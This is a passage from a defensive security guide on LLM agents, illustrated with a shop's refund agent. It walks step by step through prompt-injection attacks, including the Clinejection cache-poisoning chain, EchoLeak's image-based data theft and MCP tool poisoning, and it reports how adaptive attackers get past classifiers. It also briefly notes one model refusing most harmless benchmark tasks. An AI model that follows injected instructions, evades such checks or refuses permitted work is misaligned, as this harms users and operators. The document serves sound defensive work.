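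ISM-2134 recommends that organisations maintain the register and regularly verify it. An assessor can verify the register by comparing it with the harness's configuration. The shop's checklist item might read, "Verify that the register lists every tool the harness will execute."

### Reading the code as well as the description

A tool's description is only a programmer's summary and may be wrong, so marks filled in from it may be wrong too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers with the code behind them and found mismatches in 9.93%. Most often the description promised something the code did not do, which may waste a call but is not much of a security problem. The mismatches that matter more for security are those where the code does something the description leaves out.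 In one of their illustrations, a weather tool also stores the city the user asked about and reports it to an analytics service.

Reviewing each tool's code separately can miss leaks that happen when tools are used together. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ACaM* with two tools that look harmless. The first fetches news headlines and leaves its access token in memory that all the tools share. The second uploads the user's preferences, which are stored in the same memory, and sends the token along with them. The token reaches a server that never needed it, even though there is no attacker and the model makes no mistake.

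Santra and colleagues built a program that traces such connections through an agent's source code, and ran it on 43 real agents. They manually confirmed 123 paths that led to code execution or exposed credentials. The program also reported 15 access-control flaws, including an order lookup that required no login and leaked other customers' data. These paths exist in the code, but the researchers built working attacks for only ten of their findings. Still, an inventory should have revealed them before the agents went into use.

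A team can reasonably start by asking a language model to read the code and draft the inventory, but someone should check the draft by following each piece of private data from tool to tool. Santra and colleagues found that models working without their program's analysis reliably identified where a leak started and ended, but failed to give the full chain between those points 40% of the time. The program failed 7% of the time.

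### The worst the tools permit

For each tool that writes or sends, the register should record how much damage it could do before anyone stopped it. For payments, this is the number of refunds per minute times the largest refund times the minutes until someone intervenes.

A worst case of £50,000 a day holds only if the refund agent issues no more than its usual 100 refunds, and its tools don't enforce that limit. If several copies of the agent ran in parallel and between them issued 60 refunds of £500 every minute, they would pay out £30,000 a minute and pass a normal day's total of £9,500 in 19 seconds. If staff took 15 minutes to notice, the shop would lose £450,000.

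Teams tend to forget the third number. A spending limit in the harness caps the refunds, but without one the loss depends on how quickly a person notices, and a daily report is much too slow. The same arithmetic applies to data. At 60 customer records a minute, the agent could email the details of 3,600 customers to a stranger in an hour.

### Removing what the task does not need

The easiest way to reduce these figures is to remove tools. ISM-2156 recommends restricting agents to the minimum set of tools, functions and permissions that their purpose requires. Restricting functions matters because even a necessary tool may do more than the task requires. The refund agent needs to send email but not to choose the address. If `send_email` took a ticket number instead of an address, and ordinary code looked up the customer's address, the agent could no longer email strangers.

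Good experimental evidence supports this control. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent a simulated task, such as paying a bill, and hides an attacker's instruction in the data its tools return. Alhindi ran 249 attack cases from banking and workplace chat three times each. 48% of attacks succeeded when the agent could call every function, compared with 7% when an operating system kernel blocked every function the task did not need. Both conditions used the same model and showed it the same list of functions, so it was just as easy to fool. The kernel refused all 2,095 calls the model made to blocked functions.

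The restriction may have made the agent less useful. Without an attack, the agent completed 58% of tasks with the restricted set and 68% with every function, although that difference could be due to chance. The result is a best case, because Alhindi chose the functions for each task from the benchmark's own solutions. A real team grants tools before it knows what users will ask for, so it would grant more. The test also used only gpt-4o-mini, an old and small model.

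Every attack that still succeeded used only functions the task required. In about half of these attacks, the agent used its payment function to pay the attacker. The shop has the same problem because it can't take `issue_refund` away from a refund agent.

### Dangerous combinations

Two of the refund agent's tools only read, but they become dangerous when combined with the other two. A short test for this is whether the agent combines all three elements of Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Removing any one of them blocks this route to data theft.

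The three properties can come from different suppliers' tools or from a single server. Willison argues that the Model Context Protocol encourages people to combine tools from many sources, and that no supplier can protect a combination somebody else assembled. GitHub's official MCP server had all three properties. It could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and it could publish changes where outsiders would see them.

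The trifecta's main weakness is that it covers only data theft, as Willison (writing as simonw) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Without `send_email`, the refund agent would have no obvious way to leak customer records, but a fraudulent ticket could still cause it to pay £500.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this by widening the third property to include changing state. The rule allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: untrustworthy inputs (A), access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and the ability to change state or communicate externally (C).

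An agent that needs all three in one session should not act autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check. A session is work in one context window, so starting a new one removes any injected text. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

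Willison welcomed the rule, then updated *New prompt injection papers* with an objection. Meta's original diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, but an agent that reads strangers' text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm even without access to private data. Read strictly, the rule accounts for this because B covers sensitive systems as well as private data. An agent without B can therefore change only things that do not matter much. But this depends on the team knowing which systems are sensitive, which can be surprisingly hard to tell.

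The rule also does not cover harm that occurs without an attacker. Meta lists agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve. If the refund agent read only tickets written by the shop's own staff, it would satisfy the rule but could still pay £450 instead of £45. Meta also concedes that some useful agents will be difficult to fit within the rule, such as background processes where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

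So the rule is more useful for identifying agents that need stronger checks than for confirming that an agent is safe. The refund agent has all three properties, so the shop needs approvals and limits that an agent with two might not need.

### The Cline compromise

Cline's agent for sorting bug reports would probably have passed a quick check against the Rule of Two. Adnan Khan, who found a flaw in the agent, explains in *Clinejection* how a stranger could have used it to take over the company's software releases.

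Developers have installed Cline millions of times. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an agent that read each new issue, or bug report, on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by filing an issue. It had eight tools, including file editing, web access and a shell for running commands. It seemed to have little worth stealing, because the maintainers had restricted its GitHub permissions and the only secret it held directly was the key for the model it used.

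The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker files an issue whose title reports a tool error and tells the agent to install a helper package. The harness copies the title into the prompt, and the agent runs the installation.
2. The package runs the attacker's script during installation, before the model can inspect it.
3. The script fills the project's build cache, which its automated jobs share, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub deletes older entries to make room, and the script puts poisoned files in their place.
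4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the job that publishes the nightly test version loads the poisoned files. They steal its publishing tokens, which can also publish the main version.

Khan reproduced the start of the attack in a copy of the project, where the model followed the instructions in the title in every attempt. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several times to reach Cline, and published his account on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day and replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed another program, OpenClaw, on users' machines. Cline took about eight hours to replace it. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at the security company Endor Labs who considered the impact low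 because OpenClaw is not malicious.

The thief may have begun with an issue title. Khan found signs that somebody had poisoned the cache around the start of February. He calls the agent "the most obvious path", but could not confirm this.

The agent clearly had properties A and C. It also had B, but only through the build cache, which any automated job on GitHub can write to even if the job doesn't use caching. The cache would not have appeared in a list of the agent's eight tools. The second step of the inventory is meant to catch this kind of indirect access, though only someone who knew GitHub well would have thought of the cache.

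Removing unnecessary tools would have helped even if nobody had thought of the cache. Khan recommends limiting an issue-sorting agent to reading files and making the few GitHub requests it needs, with no general shell or file editing. Such an agent could not have installed the package.

### Third-party tools and MCP servers

A team can read its own code, but when it uses tools from outside MCP servers, it often relies on whatever the server's author chose to write. The marketplaces that list these servers offer little protection. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 listed servers, some of which used expired domains.

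A malicious tool description is the attack most specific to agents. Each tool's name, description and parameters go into the context window, so the server's author can write directly into the prompt. A currency converter's description might tell the model to read the customer's record first and pass it along as a "reference". Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a guide from an industry group, calls this tool poisoning. It also warns of attacks hidden in parameters, such as a malicious default value. The main check is a list of approved servers. Someone reviews each server's code, descriptions and parameters and documents the review, and the harness connects only to servers on the list.

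A list of approved tools does not help if a tool changes after review. Postmark, an email delivery company, describes a fake MCP package that used its name on npm. The author published 15 versions to build trust, then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. A team that had approved an earlier version and accepted updates automatically would have received the backdoor.

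The check here is to pin the version so that only the reviewed copy can run. ISM-2154 recommends pinning software dependencies to approved versions. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends verifying the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, which changes if anyone alters them. Pinning stops security fixes from arriving automatically, so the team has to review updates promptly.

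Descriptions need the same treatment. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that 3.3% of its descriptions changed within 30 days. Rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Comparing hashes finds every change, and at this rate a team with 20 approved servers would have less than one description a month to review. These figures cover the registry's short summaries rather than the descriptions that servers send to the model, which may change more or less often. To catch changes in the descriptions sent to the model, the harness should hash the tool list each time it connects and block any tool whose entry has changed until someone has reviewed it. The team can test this by changing one word of a tool's description on a test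 server.

Neither check is enough for a server that someone else runs. The operator can change the code without changing the description, and the hash will still match. The team can instead run its own copy, or send the server only data it is willing to give the operator.

Developers in a hurry can mistake a malicious package for an official one with a similar name. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* (2026) records a package whose name imitated the official server for the Postgres database. When installed, it sent the computer's name and working directory to an outside address. The approved list should therefore give each package's exact name and publisher, taken from the supplier's website. A developer who had checked with Postmark would have learned that it had never published its MCP server on npm.

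All of these checks have to happen before the server first runs. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports on fake servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and launched their malware before the agent made any tool calls. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) adds that tool approval prompts do not help, because the malware runs without a tool call. A new server should first run in a sandbox that holds nothing valuable.

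Finally, developers may connect servers without telling anyone. OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, still in beta, lists these "shadow" servers as one risk and temporary permissions that grow over time as another. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends scanning for unapproved servers and periodically reviewing approved ones. Both fit into the regular verification of the agent register.

### Four kinds of agent

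The same inventory leads to different priorities, depending on where the untrusted text comes from and what an attacker could gain:

| Kind of agent | Main untrusted text | What an attacker gains | Checks that weigh most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Bug reports, packages, other people's code | Publishing credentials and production systems | A sandbox; pinned packages; no release credentials or shared storage within reach of a job that reads strangers' text |
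| Customer service | Messages and the fields customers fill in | Payments and other customers' data | Ownership checks inside each tool; limits on amounts and numbers; recipients that code chooses |
| Browser | Every page it visits | The user's logged-in accounts | A clean browser without saved logins; limits on addresses; confirmation before purchases |
| Multi-agent | Anything that any of the agents reads | The powers of the most powerful agent | A map of which agents can pass text to which; fixed fields instead of free text |

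For a coding agent inside a company, Meta suggests removing property A by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. A public project like Cline can't do that, because it has to let strangers report bugs. Instead, it has to separate the job that reads the reports from the job that publishes the software.

Meta describes two designs for browser agents. A research assistant that visits arbitrary sites runs in a sandbox with no saved logins and little private information. A travel assistant that does hold private data may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, so it can't leak the data by composing an address that contains it. It also asks the user to confirm each booking. Both designs are hypothetical, and Meta reports no tests of them.

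Customer service agents depend most on conventional code. In one agent that Santra and colleagues examined, the authentication check was optional, and they obtained other customers' records in two of four attempts. They point out that flaws of this kind can only be fixed by changing the code, not by improving the model or prompt.

Multi-agent systems need their own check because text passes from one agent to another. Alhindi built a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers: one reads email, one checks invoices, one approves payments, one makes them and one coordinates. The team as a whole broke the Rule of Two even though each agent followed it.

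A small team can apply Alhindi's method on paper. The team first labels each agent's tools by whether they return untrusted text, return private data, or change something. It then draws an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can pass text to the second, directly or through something they share. Following the arrows gives R(U), the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, and R(P), the set that private data can reach. The system breaks the rule if any agent in both sets can change something. Four of the five agents met this condition. The approval and payment agents never read email, but untrusted text could reach them through a shared log in which the invoice agent wrote notes.

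To test the result, Alhindi put an instruction to change a supplier's bank account in an email from that supplier. In 40 runs, the instruction reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator followed it seven times. No money was lost, because the firm had already approved each invoice with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small conventional program that extracted four fields from each invoice and discarded the rest. In another 40 runs, the instruction reached no agent. The exact rates mean little because the test used one team, one malicious email and one model, but the improvement clearly came from keeping the attacker's text away from any model.

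A complaint can't be reduced to four fields as easily as an invoice can. Where agents need the full text, Alhindi suggests denying private data or the power to act to the agents that the text can reach, or cutting the links that carry the text to them.

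## Validating what the agent reads and what the model writes

The refund agent has to read complaints in full, so its model will always read some text that strangers wrote. The shop can check text before it enters the context window, and can check the model's output before anything acts on it. Output checks can give stronger guarantees because a tool call has named fields that ordinary code can compare with the shop's records, whereas no code can reliably predict what a ticket's free text will make a model do.

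### Labels, delimiters and instruction hierarchies

The harness should record where each piece of incoming text came from, as Microsoft's FIDES does with its trusted and untrusted labels. Code can do this with complete reliability, provided the label is copied along with the text. If the model summarises a ticket, the summary needs the ticket's label too, because it may contain an instruction injected into the ticket. But every ticket gets the same untrusted label, so the labels can't show which tickets are deceptive.

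Delimiting passes the label on to the model. The harness puts markers around the ticket, and the shop instructs the model to treat everything between them as data. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting, which marks or encodes the untrusted text to make its origin more obvious. An attacker who guesses the closing marker can write it into a ticket and follow it with text that appears to come from the shop, so the harness should generate a random marker each time. Even then, the model may follow an instruction inside the markers.

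*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) measured how much spotlighting helps. It extended the AgentDojo benchmark with an adaptive attacker, a second model that rewrites each injection over six rounds using only the success rates of earlier versions. On GPT-4o-mini, 52% of these attacks succeeded with no defence and 47% with spotlighting. The shop may as well use delimiters, since they take almost no effort to add, but it shouldn't rely on them.

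In an instruction hierarchy, the provider trains the model to give the developer's instructions more weight than the user's, and both more weight than tool results. The shop can't do this training, but it can undermine it by pasting a ticket into the message that contains the shop's own instructions, as Cline's harness did with bug report titles. A useful checklist item is "Verify that no untrusted text enters the developer's instructions."

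Recent models resist injections much better than older ones, though how much of this comes from hierarchies is unclear. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack cases against each of five models without adding any defence. Attacks succeeded in 36% of cases on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. They warn that the GPT-5.5 result does not show immunity, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt. They also cite a large public competition in which attackers successfully injected every frontier model tested. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the benchmark's 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the test environment with attacks.

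An instruction hierarchy can't help when the attacker's text contains no instructions. For example, an attacker can write "My parcel arrived broken" to a refund agent, which is supposed to act on such statements.

### Injection classifiers

An injection filter is usually a classifier, a small model that scores incoming text. Attackers can disguise an instruction by changing its script, Unicode characters, word boundaries or language. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* therefore recommends normalising text (converting it to a standard form) as well as judging its meaning. The harness should normalise each ticket, classify the result, and send that same version to the agent, so that the agent reads the text the classifier checked.

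Classifiers look most effective when attacks haven't been adapted to evade them. Ma and colleagues tested a classifier called PIGuard, which blocked every fixed injection in the benchmark. Once the attacker could rewrite the injections, 28% succeeded on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard also removed harmless content that the agent needed. In tests without attacks, it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 67% to 44%. DataFilter, which tries to remove only the injected part of a text, preserved nearly all the agent's usefulness but let 33% of the rewritten attacks through.

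Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was less specific. With PIGuard in place, 17% of rewritten attacks succeeded when the request named the action and all its details, compared with 54% when the request left the choice of action to whatever the agent read, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". The second figure comes from only 24 attack cases, but the difference is plausible, because an injection can look like ordinary material when the agent is supposed to take instructions from what it reads.

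"Handle this ticket" is an open-ended request. The shop could narrow it to "decide whether this ticket meets one of the four grounds for a refund", which should make the model less likely to take new tasks from the ticket.

### What may enter memory

If an agent can save notes for later, an injection can persist after the task that introduced it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, for example, planted a false payment address in an assistant's memory. The refund agent has no memory, but shops often want their agents to have it so that customers don't have to repeat themselves. OWASP's AISVS has a separate chapter on memory and embeddings.

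The harness should treat each write to memory as a tool call and check it. Four restrictions would remove most of the danger:

- The agent fills in fixed fields, such as "prefers email" or "prefers phone", and can't save free text.
- Each entry belongs to one customer, so a ticket from one person can't change what the agent remembers about another.
- Each entry carries its source and an expiry date.
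- Memory holds no fact that the shop already keeps elsewhere. The agent fetches a payment address from the payment system every time.

These restrictions keep instructions out of memory, but a false entry that fits the fields will still get in. A fraudster could record "prefers phone" and then impersonate the customer by phone.

None of the checks on incoming text gives the guarantee of a parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection however the input is worded. Delimiters, instruction hierarchies and classifiers all depend on a model to classify the attacker's text correctly. It probably will, but an attacker can keep rewording the text until the model makes a mistake.

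### The valid refund to the wrong customer

Web developers validate whatever a browser sends because the visitor controls it. An attacker may partly control what the agent's model writes, so every component that receives the model's text should validate it too. That includes the payment function, the database, the customer's browser and any other agent.

For tool calls, validation starts with a strict schema, a formal description of the fields a call may contain and the type of each. The harness rejects calls with missing fields, extra fields or values of the wrong type. Where only a few values make sense, such as the reason for a refund, the schema should list them. This catches malformed calls and some crude attacks. It does not catch the following call to `issue_refund`:

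```json
{
  "customer_id": "C-2093",
  "order_id": "7781",
  "amount": 45.00,
  "currency": "GBP"
}
```

Every field in the call has the right type, the customer and order both exist, and the amount matches the order's cost of £45. But customer C-1042 placed order 7781, and C-2093 only quoted its number in a complaint about a broken lamp. The ticket contains no instruction for a classifier to detect, and an honest customer could have caused the same call by mistyping one digit.

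According to Ma and colleagues, one goal of prompt injection is to get the agent to use a legitimate tool with arguments the attacker chose. To prevent this, code should check the arguments' values as well as their types. Before it makes a payment, it should look up who placed order 7781 and check that this was the customer logged in when the ticket was opened.

Better still, the shop could remove `customer_id` from the schema and have the harness fill it in from the login. The model should supply only what the shop has no reliable record of, so it can supply the reason for a refund but not the price of the lamp. The shop's test could read, "Verify that the harness refuses a refund on an order that the ticket's customer did not place."

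### Executing exactly what the code checked

A correct check gives no protection if what runs afterwards differs from what was checked. Suppose the model writes a JSON call that contains `amount` twice, first as 45 and then as 450. Programs that read JSON differ on which value they keep. If the checking code keeps the first and the payment service keeps the last, the check approves £45 but the shop pays £450.

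The harness should parse the model's text once, reject duplicate fields, check the resulting object and give that same object to the tool. If something such as a currency conversion changes the object after the check, the harness has to check it again. A permitted web address can redirect to a forbidden one, so the software that fetches pages should check every redirect before following it.

A check can also be out of date by the time the agent acts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if a system evaluates permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision later. In the shop, two copies of the agent might both find that an order hasn't been refunded, and then both refund it. The payment function can prevent this by locking the order's record while it checks and pays.

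### Displaying the model's answer

The agent's answers appear in a customer's browser or on a staff dashboard. If a ticket contains web code and the model repeats it, the browser may run it. Encoding prevents this by replacing characters that have a special meaning, so that `<` becomes `&lt;` and the browser shows the symbol instead of starting a command. Because web code has a grammar, encoding offers the same kind of guarantee as a parameterised query. The encoding has to suit the destination, since text that is safe in a web page may still be dangerous in a database query or a shell command.

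Links and images need a separate rule because a well-formed web address can still carry private data out. A link sends the data when the user clicks it, and an image usually sends it without a click. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) therefore recommends restricting both to approved addresses. The refund agent hardly needs links. If a reply should include a parcel-tracking link, code can add it from the order record.

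Blocking links doesn't stop the model from persuading the user to leak the data by hand. Willison imagines an injected message that asks the user to copy a block of scrambled text and paste it into another website. A warning might help, but code can't prevent this attack in general.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National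 Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

The attack began with an email from outside the company. Its sections covered subjects employees often ask about, such as leave and induction, so Copilot was more likely to retrieve it when an employee asked an ordinary question. Each section repeated the attacker's instructions. Once retrieved, the email was in the same context window as the company's private documents. The instructions told the reader to take the most sensitive information available, put it in a web address, and never mention the email.

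Copilot's answer contained an image with that address. The employee's browser tried to load the image, and the request delivered the information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, and would have seen at most a broken image.

Microsoft had a check at each stage, and each failed for a different reason:

| Stage | Microsoft's check | Why it failed | A stronger check |
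|---|---|---|---|
| The email enters | A classifier for injected instructions | The email addressed a human reader and never mentioned AI | Keep outside email out of answers about internal matters |
| Copilot writes the address | A filter that removed external links and images | It missed a less common way of writing them | Parse the answer as the browser's software will, then drop every address that is not on a list |
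| The browser loads the image | A list of sites from which the page could load images | One listed Microsoft service would fetch any address on request | Show no images that the model writes, or list only sites that can't forward requests |

The link filter failed because its rules for identifying links differed from the display software's, so what the system checked differed from what it executed.

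Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, compared eight defences without running experiments. They judged that a list of permitted addresses, a strict policy on what the browser may load, a controlled image server or human review would have stopped the automatic leak, but that tagging the email as external would not. They also judged that using only internal sources by default would have failed, yet they write elsewhere that the attack "fails by design" if outside emails never inform answers about internal projects. The second judgement is more convincing, because that separation would have kept the attacker's instructions away from the company's secrets. It would also make Copilot less useful for questions that involve both a supplier's email and an internal budget.

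The simplest check would have been to block images whose addresses the model wrote. That would have stopped the automatic leak, but data could still have leaked when an employee clicked a link, so links needed the same check. Copilot's customers could not add either check themselves. Ravia knows of no setting that would have protected them, so the responsibility lay with the company that built the application.

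A check in the browser also misses data that leaves by another route. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on a ChatGPT Deep Research agent that had access to a user's Gmail. The agent visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, so the request might never have appeared in the browser or the employer's monitoring. The list of permitted addresses has to apply to the harness's own connections as well.

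### Separating planning from untrusted text

With the checks so far, the same model still reads the ticket and chooses the actions. Willison's dual-model pattern divides these jobs. A privileged model has the tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models.

When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller an instruction to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then sends an instruction to summarize `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the controller stores as `$VAR2` and displays to the user. The privileged model receives only the two names, not the email or the summary. Willison's one exception is that the quarantined model may pass on a category chosen from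 a fixed list, because code can confirm that the category is on the list.

This protects the choice of actions but not the data they use. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses that gap. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) repeats its designers' example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has altered the notes, it may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model's plan, though sound, then sends the document there.

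CaMeL works in four steps:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter records which values each new value came from. An address taken from the meeting notes stays marked as coming from the notes.
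4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. The policy might let the agent send email only to addresses that the user already trusts, and ask the user about any other.

For the refund agent, a simplified program might look like this:

```python
ticket = read_ticket(5521)
claim = ask_quarantined_model("Find the order number and reason", ticket)
customer = get_customer_record(ticket.customer_id)
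if claim.reason == "damaged":
    order = customer.orders[claim.order_id]
    issue_refund(order.id, order.price)
```

A ticket with injected instructions can change the order number or the reason, which can affect whether the refund happens. It can't make the agent email a stranger, because the program has no line that sends email. The program also searches only this customer's orders, so another customer's order number produces an error instead of a refund. CaMeL limits which actions the ticket can cause, but it doesn't check whether the ticket is true, so a customer who falsely claims that a lamp was damaged still gets the money.

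### What CaMeL costs

Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested. At most 1.8% of attacks succeeded on any of five models, whether or not the attacker could rewrite them. CaMeL also reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models. Without an attack, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 67% to 26% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 89% to 39%. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt.

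On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the model commits to a plan before it has seen any data. If a tool's result shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, while CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program. The planning model also writes code to read results it has never seen, so a team that adopts CaMeL first has to write exact descriptions of what each tool returns.

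CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, protected each one with CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. A user then asked the team to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The first two agents correctly handled the planted text as data. Then the coordinating agent included the summary in its written request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

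Their repair splits each request between agents into two parts. One part contains instructions, and the interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering it. The other contains data that the receiving agent's planning model can't see. In tests across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the repair. The repair lowered task completion on the industrial benchmark by a further 3.2 points. It applies only to teams in which each agent takes requests from a single superior, so a team that shares a log or a message queue would need additional protection.

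The interpreter also has a known gap. Suppose a program starts with `approved = True` and changes it to `False` only if the ticket mentions a used item. If the ticket doesn't mention one, the value stays `True`, and the interpreter may still mark it as trusted even though it depends on the ticket. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some Python features, such as error handling, make this kind of dependence hard to analyse before a program runs.

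The shop can get much of the benefit with a simpler design. Most of its tickets follow a few procedures, so its programmers can write and review the program once, and the agent then needs no planning model. A quarantined model fills in an order number and picks a reason from a list, and staff handle any ticket that fits none of the procedures. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers who favour this kind of tradeoff, constraining agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". The shop's agent would be less flexible, but few of its customers want a flexible refund process.

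### The dispute between filtering and design

Supporters of filters point out that a team can add one to an existing agent without rebuilding it. A filter also works on open-ended tasks that nobody could plan in advance, and it alerts staff to attacks. Willison replies that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the 1% that gets through. EchoLeak and the results for PIGuard support his point.

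A fraudster attacking the shop can send as many tickets as he likes and see whether the money arrives. Someone attacking a company's internal assistant may get fewer attempts than a benchmark allows and often be unable to tell what worked, so filters may hold up better there than they do in the benchmark.

Microsoft advises designers to expect some attacks to succeed and to combine defences that work most of the time with defences that code enforces every time. Microsoft (2025) lists spotlighting and its Prompt Shields classifier alongside blocking known methods of data theft. Blocking known methods did not stop EchoLeak, which got data out through a variation that Microsoft's filter did not recognise. A list of permitted addresses is therefore safer than a list of forbidden methods.

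The case for building protection into an agent's design is that it does not depend on the attacker's wording. The usual objection is that the agent completes fewer tasks. The CaMeL paper concedes another problem, which Willison takes seriously: someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who see too many approval requests start agreeing to everything. Simpler designs may lose fewer tasks. ROPE allows a sensitive value into a tool call only if the value traces back to the user. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points, and 4.4% of rewritten attacks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome.

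The argument for relying on secure design is stronger when a tool can pay, send or delete, because one successful attack may do lasting harm. An agent that only sorts tickets for staff to read can reasonably rely on a filter and careful encoding. The refund agent should have both a secure design and a filter, using the filter to raise an alarm and reduce the number of attacks that reach the other checks. The shop can check whether it has come to depend on the filter by switching it off in a test environment and sending the agent tickets with known injections. The harness should still refuse every harmful call.

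## Agent identity, credentials and acting for a user

The same call to `issue_refund` can be right or wrong, depending on whether the agent is acting for the customer who placed the order. The harness and the payment service therefore both need to know whom the agent is acting for, so the shop has to decide whose identity the agent uses.

### Three ways to act for a user

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to use the user's own password, browser session or access token (a string that a program presents instead of a password). Existing systems already limit what each user can do, and those limits apply to the agent without any changes. But the agent can also do everything the user can, and no other system can distinguish its actions from the user's. If a customer denied having changed a delivery address, the shop's records could not show whether the customer or the agent had changed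 it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which an agent reuses an engineer's credentials to deploy unapproved changes and leaves only ambiguous logs.

A shared service account belongs to software rather than to a person. It works when no user is present, as in a nightly clean-up, and some older systems accept nothing else. Users also don't have to hand over their own credentials. But the agent uses the same account whichever customer wrote the ticket, so the payment service can't apply that customer's limits, and the agent can easily become a confused deputy. If several agents share the account, an investigator can't tell which of them acted.

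The third arrangement gives the agent its own identity and delegated authority, the limited permission a user passes to an agent for a task. The agent authenticates as itself and presents a token that names both parties. For a ticket from customer C-1042, the token might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "customer:C-1042",
  "act": { "sub": "agent:refund-07" },
  "aud": "refund-service",
  "scope": "refund:own-orders",
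  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

The first field identifies the customer as the subject, and `act` identifies the agent as the actor. `aud` identifies the only service that should accept the token, `scope` lists what the token permits, and `exp` is its expiry time in seconds since 1970. The authorisation server, which issues the token, signs the contents so that any change can be detected.

This takes more work because the systems behind the tools have to check both names. An outside payment company may accept only the shop's API key, a fixed secret that identifies the shop. The shop's own refund function then has to check the token and record both names before it uses the key.

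| Arrangement | What the payment service sees | Whose limits it can apply | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Customer C-1042 | The customer's | Simple tools that do one thing at the user's command |
| Shared service account | The shop's support account | The account's | Scheduled jobs with no user; older systems |
| Own identity with delegated authority | Customer C-1042, through agent refund-07 | Both | Agents that pay, send or open private records |

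Even at Level 1, AISVS requires each agent instance to have a unique cryptographic identity and forbids agents from reusing end users' credentials (requirement 9.4.1).

### The intersection rule

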